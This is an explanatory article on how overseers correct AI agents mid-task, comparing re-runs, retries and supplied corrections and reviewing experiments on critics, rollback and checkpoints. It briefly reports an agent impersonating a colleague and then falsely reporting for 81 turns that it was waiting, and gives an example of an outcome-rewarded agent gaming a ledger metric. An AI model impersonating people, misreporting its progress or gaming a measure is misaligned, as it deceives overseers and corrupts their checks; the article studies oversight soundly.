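# Correcting an AI agent in the middle of a task: re-running a step, letting the model retry, or supplying the answer

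## What it means to correct an agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or running code, and reads the result of each action before producing the next. A task can take anywhere from a few actions to hundreds. A person who notices a mistake while the agent is working can have the model generate the faulty part again, tell the model that it went wrong and let it retry, or write the correct output themselves and let the agent continue from there. They, or the company that runs the model, can also decide whether to train the model on what happened.

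These responses differ in how often they rescue the task and how much of the person's time they take. They also leave the model different text to work from, which matters. In much of the experimental evidence, a stronger model or an AI critic does the judging, so *overseer* here means either a person who judges the agent's work or an AI system that stands in for one.

To compare the options, suppose an agent reconciles a company's invoices by matching them to orders and payments, then marking each invoice in the ledger as settled or disputed. A batch takes 20 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of being wrong.

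### How an agent produces a step

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines agents as "LLMs (large language models) autonomously using tools in a loop". A program around the model, the *harness*, assembles the *context*, a text that contains the instructions, a description of the tools, the user's request and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model generates a continuation of this text. If the continuation contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and its result to the end of the context, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the old context is an exact prefix of the new one. Earlier text normally stays in place until the context grows too long,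 when the harness replaces it with something shorter.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the rule in one line:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Cₜ is the context before step t, aₜ is the action, oₜ is its result, and ⊕ means appending. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while the agent runs. So when the agent writes step 9, it can use only the text of step 3 in the context and whatever step 3 changed in files or accounts that the agent can look up.

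A *step* is a unit of the agent's work that an overseer can judge separately. It consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the result. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. The agent's designers choose where one step ends and the next begins. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, an agent for Excel that pauses so that users can check each step. They first tried a prototype on eight people, who found very fine steps verbose and very coarse ones hard to verify. PISTA therefore groups small operations together and pauses only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that later steps depend on. For the invoice agent, finding a payment, comparing the amounts and marking the ledger would together make one step of about that size.

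### Why a wrong step affects the steps after it

Suppose that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never corrects its own errors. If each step is right with probability p, a trajectory of t steps is free of error with probability pᵗ. For the invoice agent, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same two assumptions to derive the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). The agent's chance of success falls below 50% at step 14 if its accuracy per step is 95%, and at step 69 if it is 99%.

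Batches contain one wrong step on average, and about 38% contain exactly one. An overseer who perfectly corrected only the first mistake in each batch would raise the success rate from 36% to about 74%.

Real agents can do better or worse than this arithmetic implies. They sometimes notice a mistake and fix it, but a wrong step can also make later ones more likely to go wrong. The more obvious way this happens is through the environment, meaning the files, accounts and services that the agent acts on. Suppose the invoice agent assigns a payment to the wrong invoice at step 4. At step 11 it reaches the invoice that the payment belonged to, finds no payment, and marks it as disputed. The reasoning at step 11 is fine, but the entry is wrong because of the mistake at step 4.

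In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They also had an AI annotator, Claude, read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to its origin. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run. On a 20-step task, that would mean a fault around step 4 and a gap of about 13 steps. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate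 how often agents recover from an early fault unaided. The results do suggest that an overseer who reads along could often find evidence of an error before the run fails.

A wrong step can also make later steps worse just by being in the history the model reads. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them turn after turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They then edited the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and making the model larger did not remove the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

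That task is artificial. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, looked for the same effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They interrupted unfinished runs, inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house, and let the agent continue. The success rate fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, but the failed actions lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. The effect is modest and was measured in a single environment, but it means that undoing what a bad step did and removing the record of it are separate jobs.

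### Re-run, retry and supplied correction

A *verdict* is the overseer's judgement that a step is right or wrong. Verdicts can be mistaken, and it may be unclear which step was at fault even after the run is over. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, and the AI annotator placed the origin of the failure earlier in 37 of those. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the humans were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, while the AI was looking for the earliest step that led to the failure. An overseer in the middle of a task has less information than either the human or the AI annotators had.

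Intervening can also spoil a task that was going well. An intervention's *recovery rate* is the share of otherwise failing tasks that it causes to succeed. Its *disruption rate* is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it causes to fail.

Once the overseer rejects a step, somebody usually has to undo it. *Rollback* means returning the agent and its environment to the state before the rejected step. This is easy if the overseer judges a proposed action before the harness carries it out. It can be difficult afterwards, because deleting lines from the context does not unsend an email. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that with current rollback software, an agent can repeat an action, such as a payment, after the restore.

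The overseer can then choose a *re-run*, in which the harness has the model generate the rejected step again from the same context, with no mention of the rejection. The new output can differ only because the harness samples at random from the possible continuations, using probabilities the model assigns. With the randomness switched off, the same context produces the same step.

In a *retry*, the overseer tells the model that the step was wrong, and perhaps why, and the model tries again. The message might just be "wrong", or it might explain that the payment belongs to the March order, not the April one. Many harnesses leave the failed attempt in the context along with the message.

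A *supplied correction* is a correct output that the overseer writes to replace the model's own output for a step. The agent then continues from text it did not produce. A person may also take over for more than one step. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, a study of people who intervene while an agent uses the web, defines an intervention as a run of consecutive steps under human control and measures how often the agent gets control back.

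| Response | What it tells the model | What it asks of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Nothing | A verdict on the step, then a verdict on each new output |
| Retry | That the step was wrong, and perhaps why | A verdict, a reason if the overseer gives one, then a verdict on the new attempt |
| Supplied correction | The correct output, sometimes with a note that a person wrote it | A verdict and the correct output itself |

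Software for building agents offers similar options under other names. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a component that pauses an agent before it uses a tool. A person can then approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer in place of the tool. An edit is a supplied correction, and a rejection with feedback leads to a retry, but none of the options corresponds to a re-run. In one mode, the software adds a note after an edit saying that a human reviewer replaced the call, though developers can turn the note off. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large one may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once.

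The same label can mean different kinds of correction in different products. In the prototype that Sabouri and colleagues tested, the "Edit" button let users request a retry. It opened a box for an instruction such as "use 3 decimal places for growth percentages", and the agent then redid the step and updated the later ones. Five of the eight participants were reluctant to use it because they could not predict what else would change. PISTA therefore keeps the original sequence alongside the new one so that users can compare them.

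Some cases fall between a re-run and a retry. In an example from *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a coding agent picks a visual style for a web page without asking. The user opens a new branch from the point just before the agent began to build and tells it to settle the style with him first. As in a re-run, the agent cannot see its rejected design, but it does have new information from the user. That information probably matters more, so the case is closer to a retry.

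The research literature also uses "retry" for re-runs. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) contrasts "retrying" with "repairing", and by "retrying" it means blind resampling without feedback. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) includes a condition that repeats the retry prompt without feedback. Gumaan uses "retry" for an attempt from a clean context after the harness has deleted the failed one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a retry from the same prompt, evidence and workspace "has learned nothing about the failure", but this is a re-run as defined above. A claim about whether retries work therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the model was told about the rejection.

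### What happens to the task and what happens to the model

All of this concerns the current batch of invoices. Whether to improve how the agent handles next month's batch is a separate decision. The two are easy to confuse because correcting a colleague normally fixes the current work and improves their later work too.

By default, correcting an agent affects only the current trajectory. The model's weights don't change, and the next task starts from a new context. A correction can outlast the task if the harness stores it as a note. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes instruction files that users write and notes that the model writes from users' corrections and preferences. The harness adds both to the context at the start of later sessions, but according to the documentation, nothing enforces them. A developer can also change the weights by training the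 model on the corrected outputs, or only on verdicts about its outputs.

Any way of correcting the task can be combined with any decision about training the model. An accountant can supply the right match for an invoice without anyone ever training on it. An overseer can also re-run a step until the output is acceptable, which gives the model no feedback at the time, and the developer can train on the accepted output a week later.

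The choice of correction affects the kind of training data it produces. Outputs the model produced itself, including those from a successful re-run or retry, are *on-policy*, while those from a person or another model are *off-policy*. A related problem is *covariate shift*, the gap between the situations a model was trained on and those its own actions lead it into. For example, an invoice agent trained only on ledgers that an accountant kept correct at every step has had no practice with the partly wrong ledgers its own mistakes produce.

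### Where the idea of supervising steps comes from

The argument for judging an AI system's steps as well as its results predates today's agents. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay on the research programme of Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole on a measure of its final results, and its parts take whatever form improves that measure. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope for process-based reasons, because they understood its modules and deployment plan and had no record of similar launches to rely on.

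Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer process to outcomes. First, for some of the most important tasks, such as forecasts over decades or policy decisions, the outcomes arrive too late to train on, if they arrive at all. Second, a capable system that is rewarded for outcomes has an incentive to game the measure. If a company scores the invoice agent on whether the ledger balances, the agent can make it balance by booking every discrepancy to a miscellaneous account. An accountant who looks at that step can catch this even though the total looks right.

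They concede that end-to-end training nearly always improves a system on any single metric, and that outcome-based systems won in computer vision and language processing. They expect most systems to fall somewhere in between. They credit most of what is new in the essay to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Others dispute the argument itself, as in the reply *Thoughts on process-based supervision*.

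*Process supervision* has since become the general name for judging or rewarding single steps instead of the final result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared the two on a set of mathematics problems and found that feedback on each step gave significantly better performance, even when only the outcomes were scored. One reason may be that feedback on the final answer doesn't show which step was wrong. Judging steps can take expertise, however. CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of chip design, where anyone can measure the power consumption of the finished layout but only a chip designer can judge the choices along the way. Stuhlmüller and Byun were writing mainly about how to build and train systems, but an overseer who corrects an agent in the middle of a task makes the same kind of judgement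 during the work and needs the same kind of expertise. There is also more to check, since the invoice ledger has 20 matches along the way and only one total at the end.

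## When interrupting the agent helps and when it does harm

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for weighing the tasks an overseer rescues against the tasks it spoils, which a team can test on a small sample of tasks. In nearly all the experiments below, an AI critic or another AI model does the judging, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to a human overseer.

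### The break-even failure rate

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks alone, failing F and succeeding at S, then attempts the same tasks with an overseer who can interrupt. With the overseer, C of the F failures become successes (recoveries) and B of the S successes become failures (disruptions), so the share of tasks that succeed changes by (C − B)/N.

Now write p = F/N for the failure rate, r = C/F for the recovery rate and d = B/S for the disruption rate. Then C = p·r·N and B = (1 − p)·d·N, which gives

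change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Rearranging,

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. If interruptions never disrupt anything, this rate is zero and oversight can only help. If r and d are equal, the agent has to fail more than half its tasks before interrupting helps on balance. The rule is arithmetic and holds for any overseer and any kind of correction, so the interesting question is what values r and d take in practice.

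Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model. The agent failed about 89% of the tasks. Interruptions recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so they would help only if the agent failed more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, of the tasks. The rule predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 measured in the pilot.

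Interrupting helped overall, even though it ruined more than half of the successful runs, because few runs were successful to begin with. In 100 such tasks, about 11 of the 89 failures recover and about 6 of the 11 successes break. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, interrupting the same agent reduced the number of successes. In one set of 100 questions, the agent failed 42 on its own, and interrupting it fixed 7 of those failures but broke 11 of the 58 successes.

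| | ALFWorld pilot | HotPotQA, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate p | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Recovery rate r | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Disruption rate d | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Break-even failure rate | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Change in success | +4.5 points (predicted) | −4 points |

The disruption rate was much lower on HotPotQA, yet interrupting did net harm there. The paper's own text confuses counts with rates. It uses "d/r < 1" as shorthand for more recoveries than disruptions, but in the pilot, recoveries outnumbered disruptions even though d was nearly five times r. The paper also advises against interrupting when d exceeds r, which would have ruled out its own successful pilot. Whether interrupting helps depends on how p compares with the break-even rate, or equivalently on whether recoveries outnumber disruptions.

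The number of tasks an intervention fixes and the number it breaks are both worth reporting, not only the difference. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), added guidance for a web agent changed the outcome of 34 out of 165 tasks for a net gain of six, so it fixed 20 tasks and broke 14. A team that could tell in advance which tasks the guidance would hurt could withhold it from those and gain many more than six.

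### A critic that predicted failure well and still did harm

For their main experiment, Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from agent runs. They labelled each step by whether the run eventually succeeded, so the critic learned to predict failed runs rather than to recognise wrong steps. On tasks it had not seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher failure score to a random example from a failing run than to one from a successful run.

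When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness intervened, up to three times per run. One version rolled back the latest action and let the agent try again, while the other kept the action and appended a warning that it might lead to failure. Each version was tested with the critic's raw scores and with *calibrated* scores, rescaled to bring the stated probabilities closer to the real failure frequencies. The table shows how often each agent succeeded alone and the range of changes, in points, across the four variants. GAIA is a benchmark of research questions that require tools.

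| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%; −7.3 to −2.3 | 18.9%; −10.0 to −4.4 | 5.8%; +1.1 to +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%; −3.6 to 0.0 | 34.4%; −11.1 to −3.3 | 14.7%; −1.3 to +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%; −29.3 to −25.5 | 46.7%; −34.5 to −30.0 | 16.1%; −0.8 to +0.5 |

No variant beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and even the best one lowered MiniMax's GAIA score by 30 points. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there could be noise, but MiniMax's can't be. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on the full set of 202 household tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction more than its size. The direction matched the pilot's, but the gain would have been about 8 points if the pilot's values of r and d had held on the full set, where the agent failed 94% of the time.

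On HotPotQA, every disruption came from an interruption in the first two steps of a run that would have answered correctly right away. In one run, Qwen immediately had the right name when asked which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, the agent started a search, the critic interrupted the search, and the run ended without an answer. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

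Vasudev and colleagues recommend banning interruptions in the first two steps, and estimate that this recovers two or three points. I would hesitate to apply this rule beyond quick question answering.

On ALFWorld, interruptions no longer helped Qwen when only late ones were allowed. It succeeded on 4.3% of tasks with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, compared with 5.8% with no interruptions.

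Several other changes to the set-up made little difference. With the critic's threshold set anywhere from 40% to 90%, Qwen still scored at least 3 points lower on HotPotQA than it did unassisted. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the original with 0.6 billion, probably because both were trained on the same small dataset.

The wording of the message mattered in some cases. The standard rollback included a message, so this report calls it a retry, while a silent rollback is a re-run. On HotPotQA, Qwen scored 54.7% with the retry and 53.7% with the re-run, and GLM scored 70.0% and 68.0%. These results are close to a tie, since the experiment could only detect differences of about five points. Adding a fuller explanation, written by the agent's own model, to the appended warning raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without intervention,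 and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. A warning can lower scores in this way when it leads the model to abandon correct work.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to use a correction limits performance more than the critic's accuracy does. Their comparison with random timing seems to support this. Qwen scored 51.0% on HotPotQA with the critic's interruptions and 49.0% with random interruptions at the same rate.

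But a critic that barely beats random timing isn't accurate in the way an overseer needs. In the set of 100 questions above, 78 runs had three or more interruptions, although Qwen alone would have failed only 42. At least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded must therefore have been interrupted. A critic can have a high AUROC and still interrupt this many good runs, because AUROC measures how well it ranks examples, not how many good runs cross the threshold. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting AUROC, but much weaker evidence that accurate verdicts don't help. The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions can't settle whether they do, because the counts show more recoveries than disruptions for Qwen and GLM on benchmarks where both agents did worse with interruptions.

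### The most that perfect timing could gain

If an overseer interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain for calibrated rollback on HotPotQA. They compared it with a different use of computing power, letting the agent finish two attempts and having a perfect judge pick the better one.

| Points gained over the agent alone | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
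|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly timed rollback | 7.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Better of two finished attempts | 11.0 | 6.7 | 11.0 |

Choosing between finished attempts could improve results more than interrupting, because it never disturbs a run in progress. But it requires a second full run and a judge that can recognise the better result, and the actual critic was poor at this. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Choosing also can't undo actions the worse attempt has already taken, such as sending an email.

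The low ceiling applies to this correction, a rollback with a generic message, though the paper treats it as a limit on correcting agents mid-task in general. Qwen's gain of 7.7 points implies that the correction rescued about 18% of failing runs. With the same perfect timing, a correction that rescued half of them would gain over 21 points.

Corrections with more content reach similar recovery rates in some settings. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had AI supervisors watch an agent do back-office work for a simulated retailer. Once per run, the supervisor could replace an irreversible action, such as a refund, with another action before the agent carried it out. As a control, they replayed the agent's own action from the same point and subtracted that success rate. The replacement raised success by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the supervisor, on 62 runs heading for failure,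 and changed almost nothing on 25 runs heading for success. One of the two best supervisors was a small open-weight model that also served as one of the supervised agents, so the supervisor doesn't always have to be the stronger model. Canale and Soulis kept only runs whose outcome was stable when replayed, and a stable success is hard to disrupt, so the near absence of harm is less impressive than it looks.

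In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) had a stronger model rewrite erroneous steps taken by systems of several cooperating agents. In four of seven set-ups, the share of failed runs that then succeeded was 23 to 46 percentage points higher than when the runs were replayed unchanged. The other three set-ups showed no clear benefit. Most runs that had originally succeeded still did so after the rewrite, and the largest drop in their success rate compared with unchanged replay was about 6 points.

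The response to an alarm can matter more than the alarm itself. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding agents when a monitor predicted they would fail. The success rate went from 66.6% to 66.8% when the agents restarted from scratch, and to 71.8% when the same alarms were followed by a restart with the option of reusing earlier edits.

### Which step to correct, and with what

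Knowing that an agent will probably fail isn't enough to decide whether to intervene, because help may not work. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks from the same point with different responses. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over to an expert was the best choice in 46% of cases, and giving up was best in 48%, because the expert would fail too. They then trained a controller on the outcomes of intervening and tested it on 300 new tasks, with a stronger model as the expert. It handed over less often than a controller that acted on failure risk (35% vs. 48%) and succeeded more often (45% vs. 37%).

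Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effect of correction at every step. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, a simulated web shop (WebShop) and a set of simulated phone and office apps (AppWorld). At each step before the last, they inserted each of four kinds of message and let the agent run to the end, which produced about 82,000 continuations:

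- **Reflection:** the agent's own model takes stock of its progress towards the goal.
- **Critic feedback:** a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment, then sends a critique and a corrected next action, or nothing if it finds no fault.
- **Stronger-model assistance:** a stronger model writes the next action and the agent carries it out.
- **Memory-based guidance:** an advisor compares the run with notes on how the agent has failed at other tasks, and suggests what to do next.

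All four leave the latest step in place and try to improve the steps after it, so none of them re-runs a step. Stronger-model assistance is closest to supplying a correction, but it provides the next action rather than replacing the last one.

In AppWorld runs that had originally succeeded, all four kinds of correction lowered the success rate when applied at a random step, by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Some of that drop would occur without any correction message, because a successful run can fail when the agent redoes the rest of it from a middle step. Correcting every run once raised Gemma's success rate on AppWorld but lowered Qwen's by 9.9 points.

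The first wrong step was often a poor place to intervene. In AppWorld runs that a correction could rescue, the first step a judge marked as wrong was typically in the last third of the run, while the most helpful places to correct were in the middle. Corrections also helped less after a step judged wrong than after one judged right. A plausible explanation is that, in this design, the message arrives after the wrong step has taken effect, while earlier advice might have prevented it.

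The best point in a run to interrupt an agent depends on whether the correction undoes the error, by rolling back the faulty step and replacing it, or only comments on it. In experiments by Canale and Soulis, models read a whole failed run and then chose an action to replace. Replacing the step that most other models also blamed gained 48 points on average, against 31 for other steps, and replacements in the middle of the run did worst.

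The four kinds of correction also worked best at different steps, so a step where a hint helps may be a bad place to take over. Li and colleagues ranked the steps of each failed run by how much each kind of correction would help there. The correlations between these rankings were only 0.02 to 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations were somewhat higher, at 0.17 to 0.66, for which runs were worth correcting at all.

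Li and colleagues then trained a rule, called VoS, to decide from the agent's uncertainty whether and where to correct. It limits the share of successful runs it disturbs, with a target between 5% and 30%. The rule works online, during the run, or offline, by rolling back a finished run before anyone accepts the result. With memory-based guidance, it improved on the unassisted agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode, by 7.8 points on average. The median gain was about 5 points. Gains of 25.9 and 18.6 points for Qwen on ALFWorld raised the average, but Qwen gained only about 1 point on AppWorld.

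The appendix reports gains separately for each kind of correction, but only for Gemma, with a separate rule trained for each kind. The figures are points gained over the unassisted agent, first offline and then online.

| Correction | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based guidance | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| Reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Critic feedback | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
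| Stronger-model assistance | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Best predicted kind at each step | 3.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 7.4 | 4.7 / 5.5 |

Among the single kinds of intervention, memory-based guidance scored highest in every column, and letting the rule pick a kind at each step did not consistently improve results. Guidance had more information to work with, because its notes came from earlier failures on the same benchmark. Part of the gain also comes from running again. For Gemma on ALFWorld, the offline gain falls from 10.7 points to 5.0 after subtracting the gain from continuing from the same step with no message.

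### How far the results carry over to a person

The disruption rate is the share of good runs that the overseer interrupts, times the chance that an interruption breaks a good run. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that the overseer interrupts, times the chance that the correction rescues one. With better verdicts, the overseer interrupts fewer good runs and more failing ones. Better verdicts do little to change the chance that an interruption breaks a good run or rescues a failing one, which depends on the correction and the agent.

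A person who left most good runs alone would have avoided much of the harm that the critic did on HotPotQA. But even an overseer who judges every step correctly will often interrupt unnecessarily if they stop the agent at every mistake. Huang and colleagues found local errors in 54% of successful runs, using an AI judge whose labels mostly held up when people checked them. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used computers and websites. The agents repaired 725 of them unaided, typically within two or three steps. Waiting is safer when the next few actions can be undone.

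Human verdicts can also be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. When they missed the defects, they were often highly confident. The participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) overlooked small but consequential errors in records of an agent's actions. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Hindsight also makes an overseer's judgement look better than it is. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models that Canale and Soulis tested, gained 45 points when it corrected runs it knew had failed, but 31 points on the same runs when it had to decide as they unfolded.

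People have information that an AI critic lacks. Some of the users in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* stepped in because they had never told the agent which brand they wanted, and only noticed when they saw it choose. The agent could not have learned their preference by reconsidering, so a correction that supplies it should rescue more runs than a generic warning. Good advice can still fail. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examined runs that succeeded without advice but failed with it, and in nearly all of them the advice was correct but the agent failed to follow it.

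Interrupting also helps less as agents improve. Take the invoice agent, which gets 36% of its batches fully right. Suppose an accountant interrupts 90% of the failing batches and rescues half of those, but also interrupts 10% of the good batches and spoils a fifth of those. Then r is 0.45, d is 0.02, and oversight adds about 28 points to the success rate. Oversight breaks even when the agent fails on about 4% of its batches. If a better model fails on only 2%, the same accountant, with the same r and d, lowers the success rate by about 1 point. A similar limit applies to robots. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated that if a robot responds to alarms by stopping and resetting, even an idealised detector can raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of cases before the resets do more harm than good.

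### The pilot test

Vasudev and colleagues propose measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before switching on any intervention. The other experiments suggest some additions, and with those the procedure looks like this:

1. Fix the intervention in detail: who judges, what they see, how often they may step in, and whether a rejection leads to a re-run, a retry or a supplied correction. Each combination has its own r and d.
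2. Draw tasks from the agent's real workload, and run them where mistakes have no outside effects.
3. Run every task with and without the overseer from the same starting state, several times each if possible. A human overseer should not know how the unassisted run ended.
4. Add a control in which the harness restores the run at the same points and continues without a correction. For one system that Huang and colleagues tested, only 37% of successful runs succeeded again when replayed unchanged. Without the control, the other 63% would look like disruptions.
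5. If the correction includes a message, consider a sham message as well. In *FIRE* (2026), real advice led to 17 passes in 28 attempts and a sham at the same moments to 10, against 11 with no intervention.
6. Count the recoveries and disruptions, calculate p, r and d, and intervene only if p exceeds d/(r + d) by a clear margin.

A rough margin of error for the change in success is 2·√(B + C)/N. At the household pilot's rates, running 50 tasks once would give about 5 recoveries and 3 disruptions, for a gain of 4.5 points with a margin of about 12 points. Bringing the margin below the gain would take more than 300 tasks. A 50-task pilot will reliably detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but it can't confirm a small benefit. The estimate of d is especially unreliable when the agent rarely succeeds, because it is then based on only a few runs.

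The pilot's result may not hold for a different agent, set of tasks or overseer. Vasudev and colleagues expect estimates from one kind of task to transfer poorly to another. Wang, Lyu and colleagues found that written feedback that helps a weak coding agent lowers the success rate of a strong one, so a team that upgrades the model should run the pilot again.

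## Running the rejected step again from the same point

Re-running a step takes less work from the overseer than any other correction, because they only have to judge whether each output is right. It works well if the model made the mistake by chance in sampling, but badly if it would make the same mistake nearly every time. In the experiments below, tests, programs or AI judges checked the outputs, not people.

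### Restoring the agent to the point before the mistake

When the overseer rejects a step, the harness does the following:

1. It stops the agent, so that no more steps build on the wrong one.
2. It restores the environment to its state just before the rejected step.
3. It cuts the context back to the same point, which removes the rejected step and everything after it.
4. It has the model generate the step again.
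5. It shows the new output to the overseer, who judges it as they judged the first.

To rerun a rejected step from where it began, the harness needs a *checkpoint*, a copy of the context and the environment saved at the same moment. The later a step is rejected, the more work is lost. If the accountant rejects step 4 of the invoice batch immediately, the agent loses only that step. If they notice the mistake at step 11, the agent also loses steps 5 to 11, most of which were probably fine, and the accountant has to judge new versions of them all.

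In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the context and the files in the agent's working directory each time the model produces an output. They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4 as the agent and programs to judge the results. The agent decides when to go back and how far, and it keeps a summary of the failed attempt, so these are retries rather than re-runs. But Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time, which separates the effect of restoring the files from that of restoring the context.

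| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent never goes back | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the summary of the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than never going back. The agent then has no record of the abandoned attempt, but the files still contain the changes that attempt made. The invoice agent would have the same problem if its context ended at step 3 and the ledger still had the wrong entry from step 4.

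The version without a summary is the closest to a re-run, and it also did worse than never going back. Zhuang and colleagues set the model to always pick the most probable continuation in their main experiments. If they did the same in this test, an agent that returned to an earlier context had little chance of doing anything new. The result is therefore only weak evidence against re-runs, though it is a good reason to keep some randomness in the model's choices.

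Commercial tools restore less than this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a menu that restores the conversation, the code or both. The tool creates a checkpoint at each user prompt, not at each of the agent's steps, so a user who rejects one step in a long turn has to go back to the prompt that started it. It doesn't track file changes the agent makes through shell commands, and usually doesn't track edits by helper agents. Restoring both the conversation and the code can therefore leave files that don't match the context. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering agents during training, restores running programs as well as the files and the context, all from the same point.

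The harness also needs to go back far enough. If the invoice agent decided at step 1 to match payments by amount alone, re-running step 4 will probably produce the same wrong match. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, and their AI annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Nobody carried out these restores, so the numbers are estimates. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) has a model choose the checkpoint. The model receives a warning that a checkpoint with the same obstacle will lead to the same failure, and a count of how many times the system has already tried each checkpoint without success.

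### Actions that nobody can take back

Zhuang and colleagues' system cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the invoice agent emailed a supplier at step 4 to dispute an invoice, cutting the context back to step 3 removes the agent's only record of the email. A re-run may then send a second email that contradicts the first. If step 4 made a payment instead, the re-run may pay the supplier twice.

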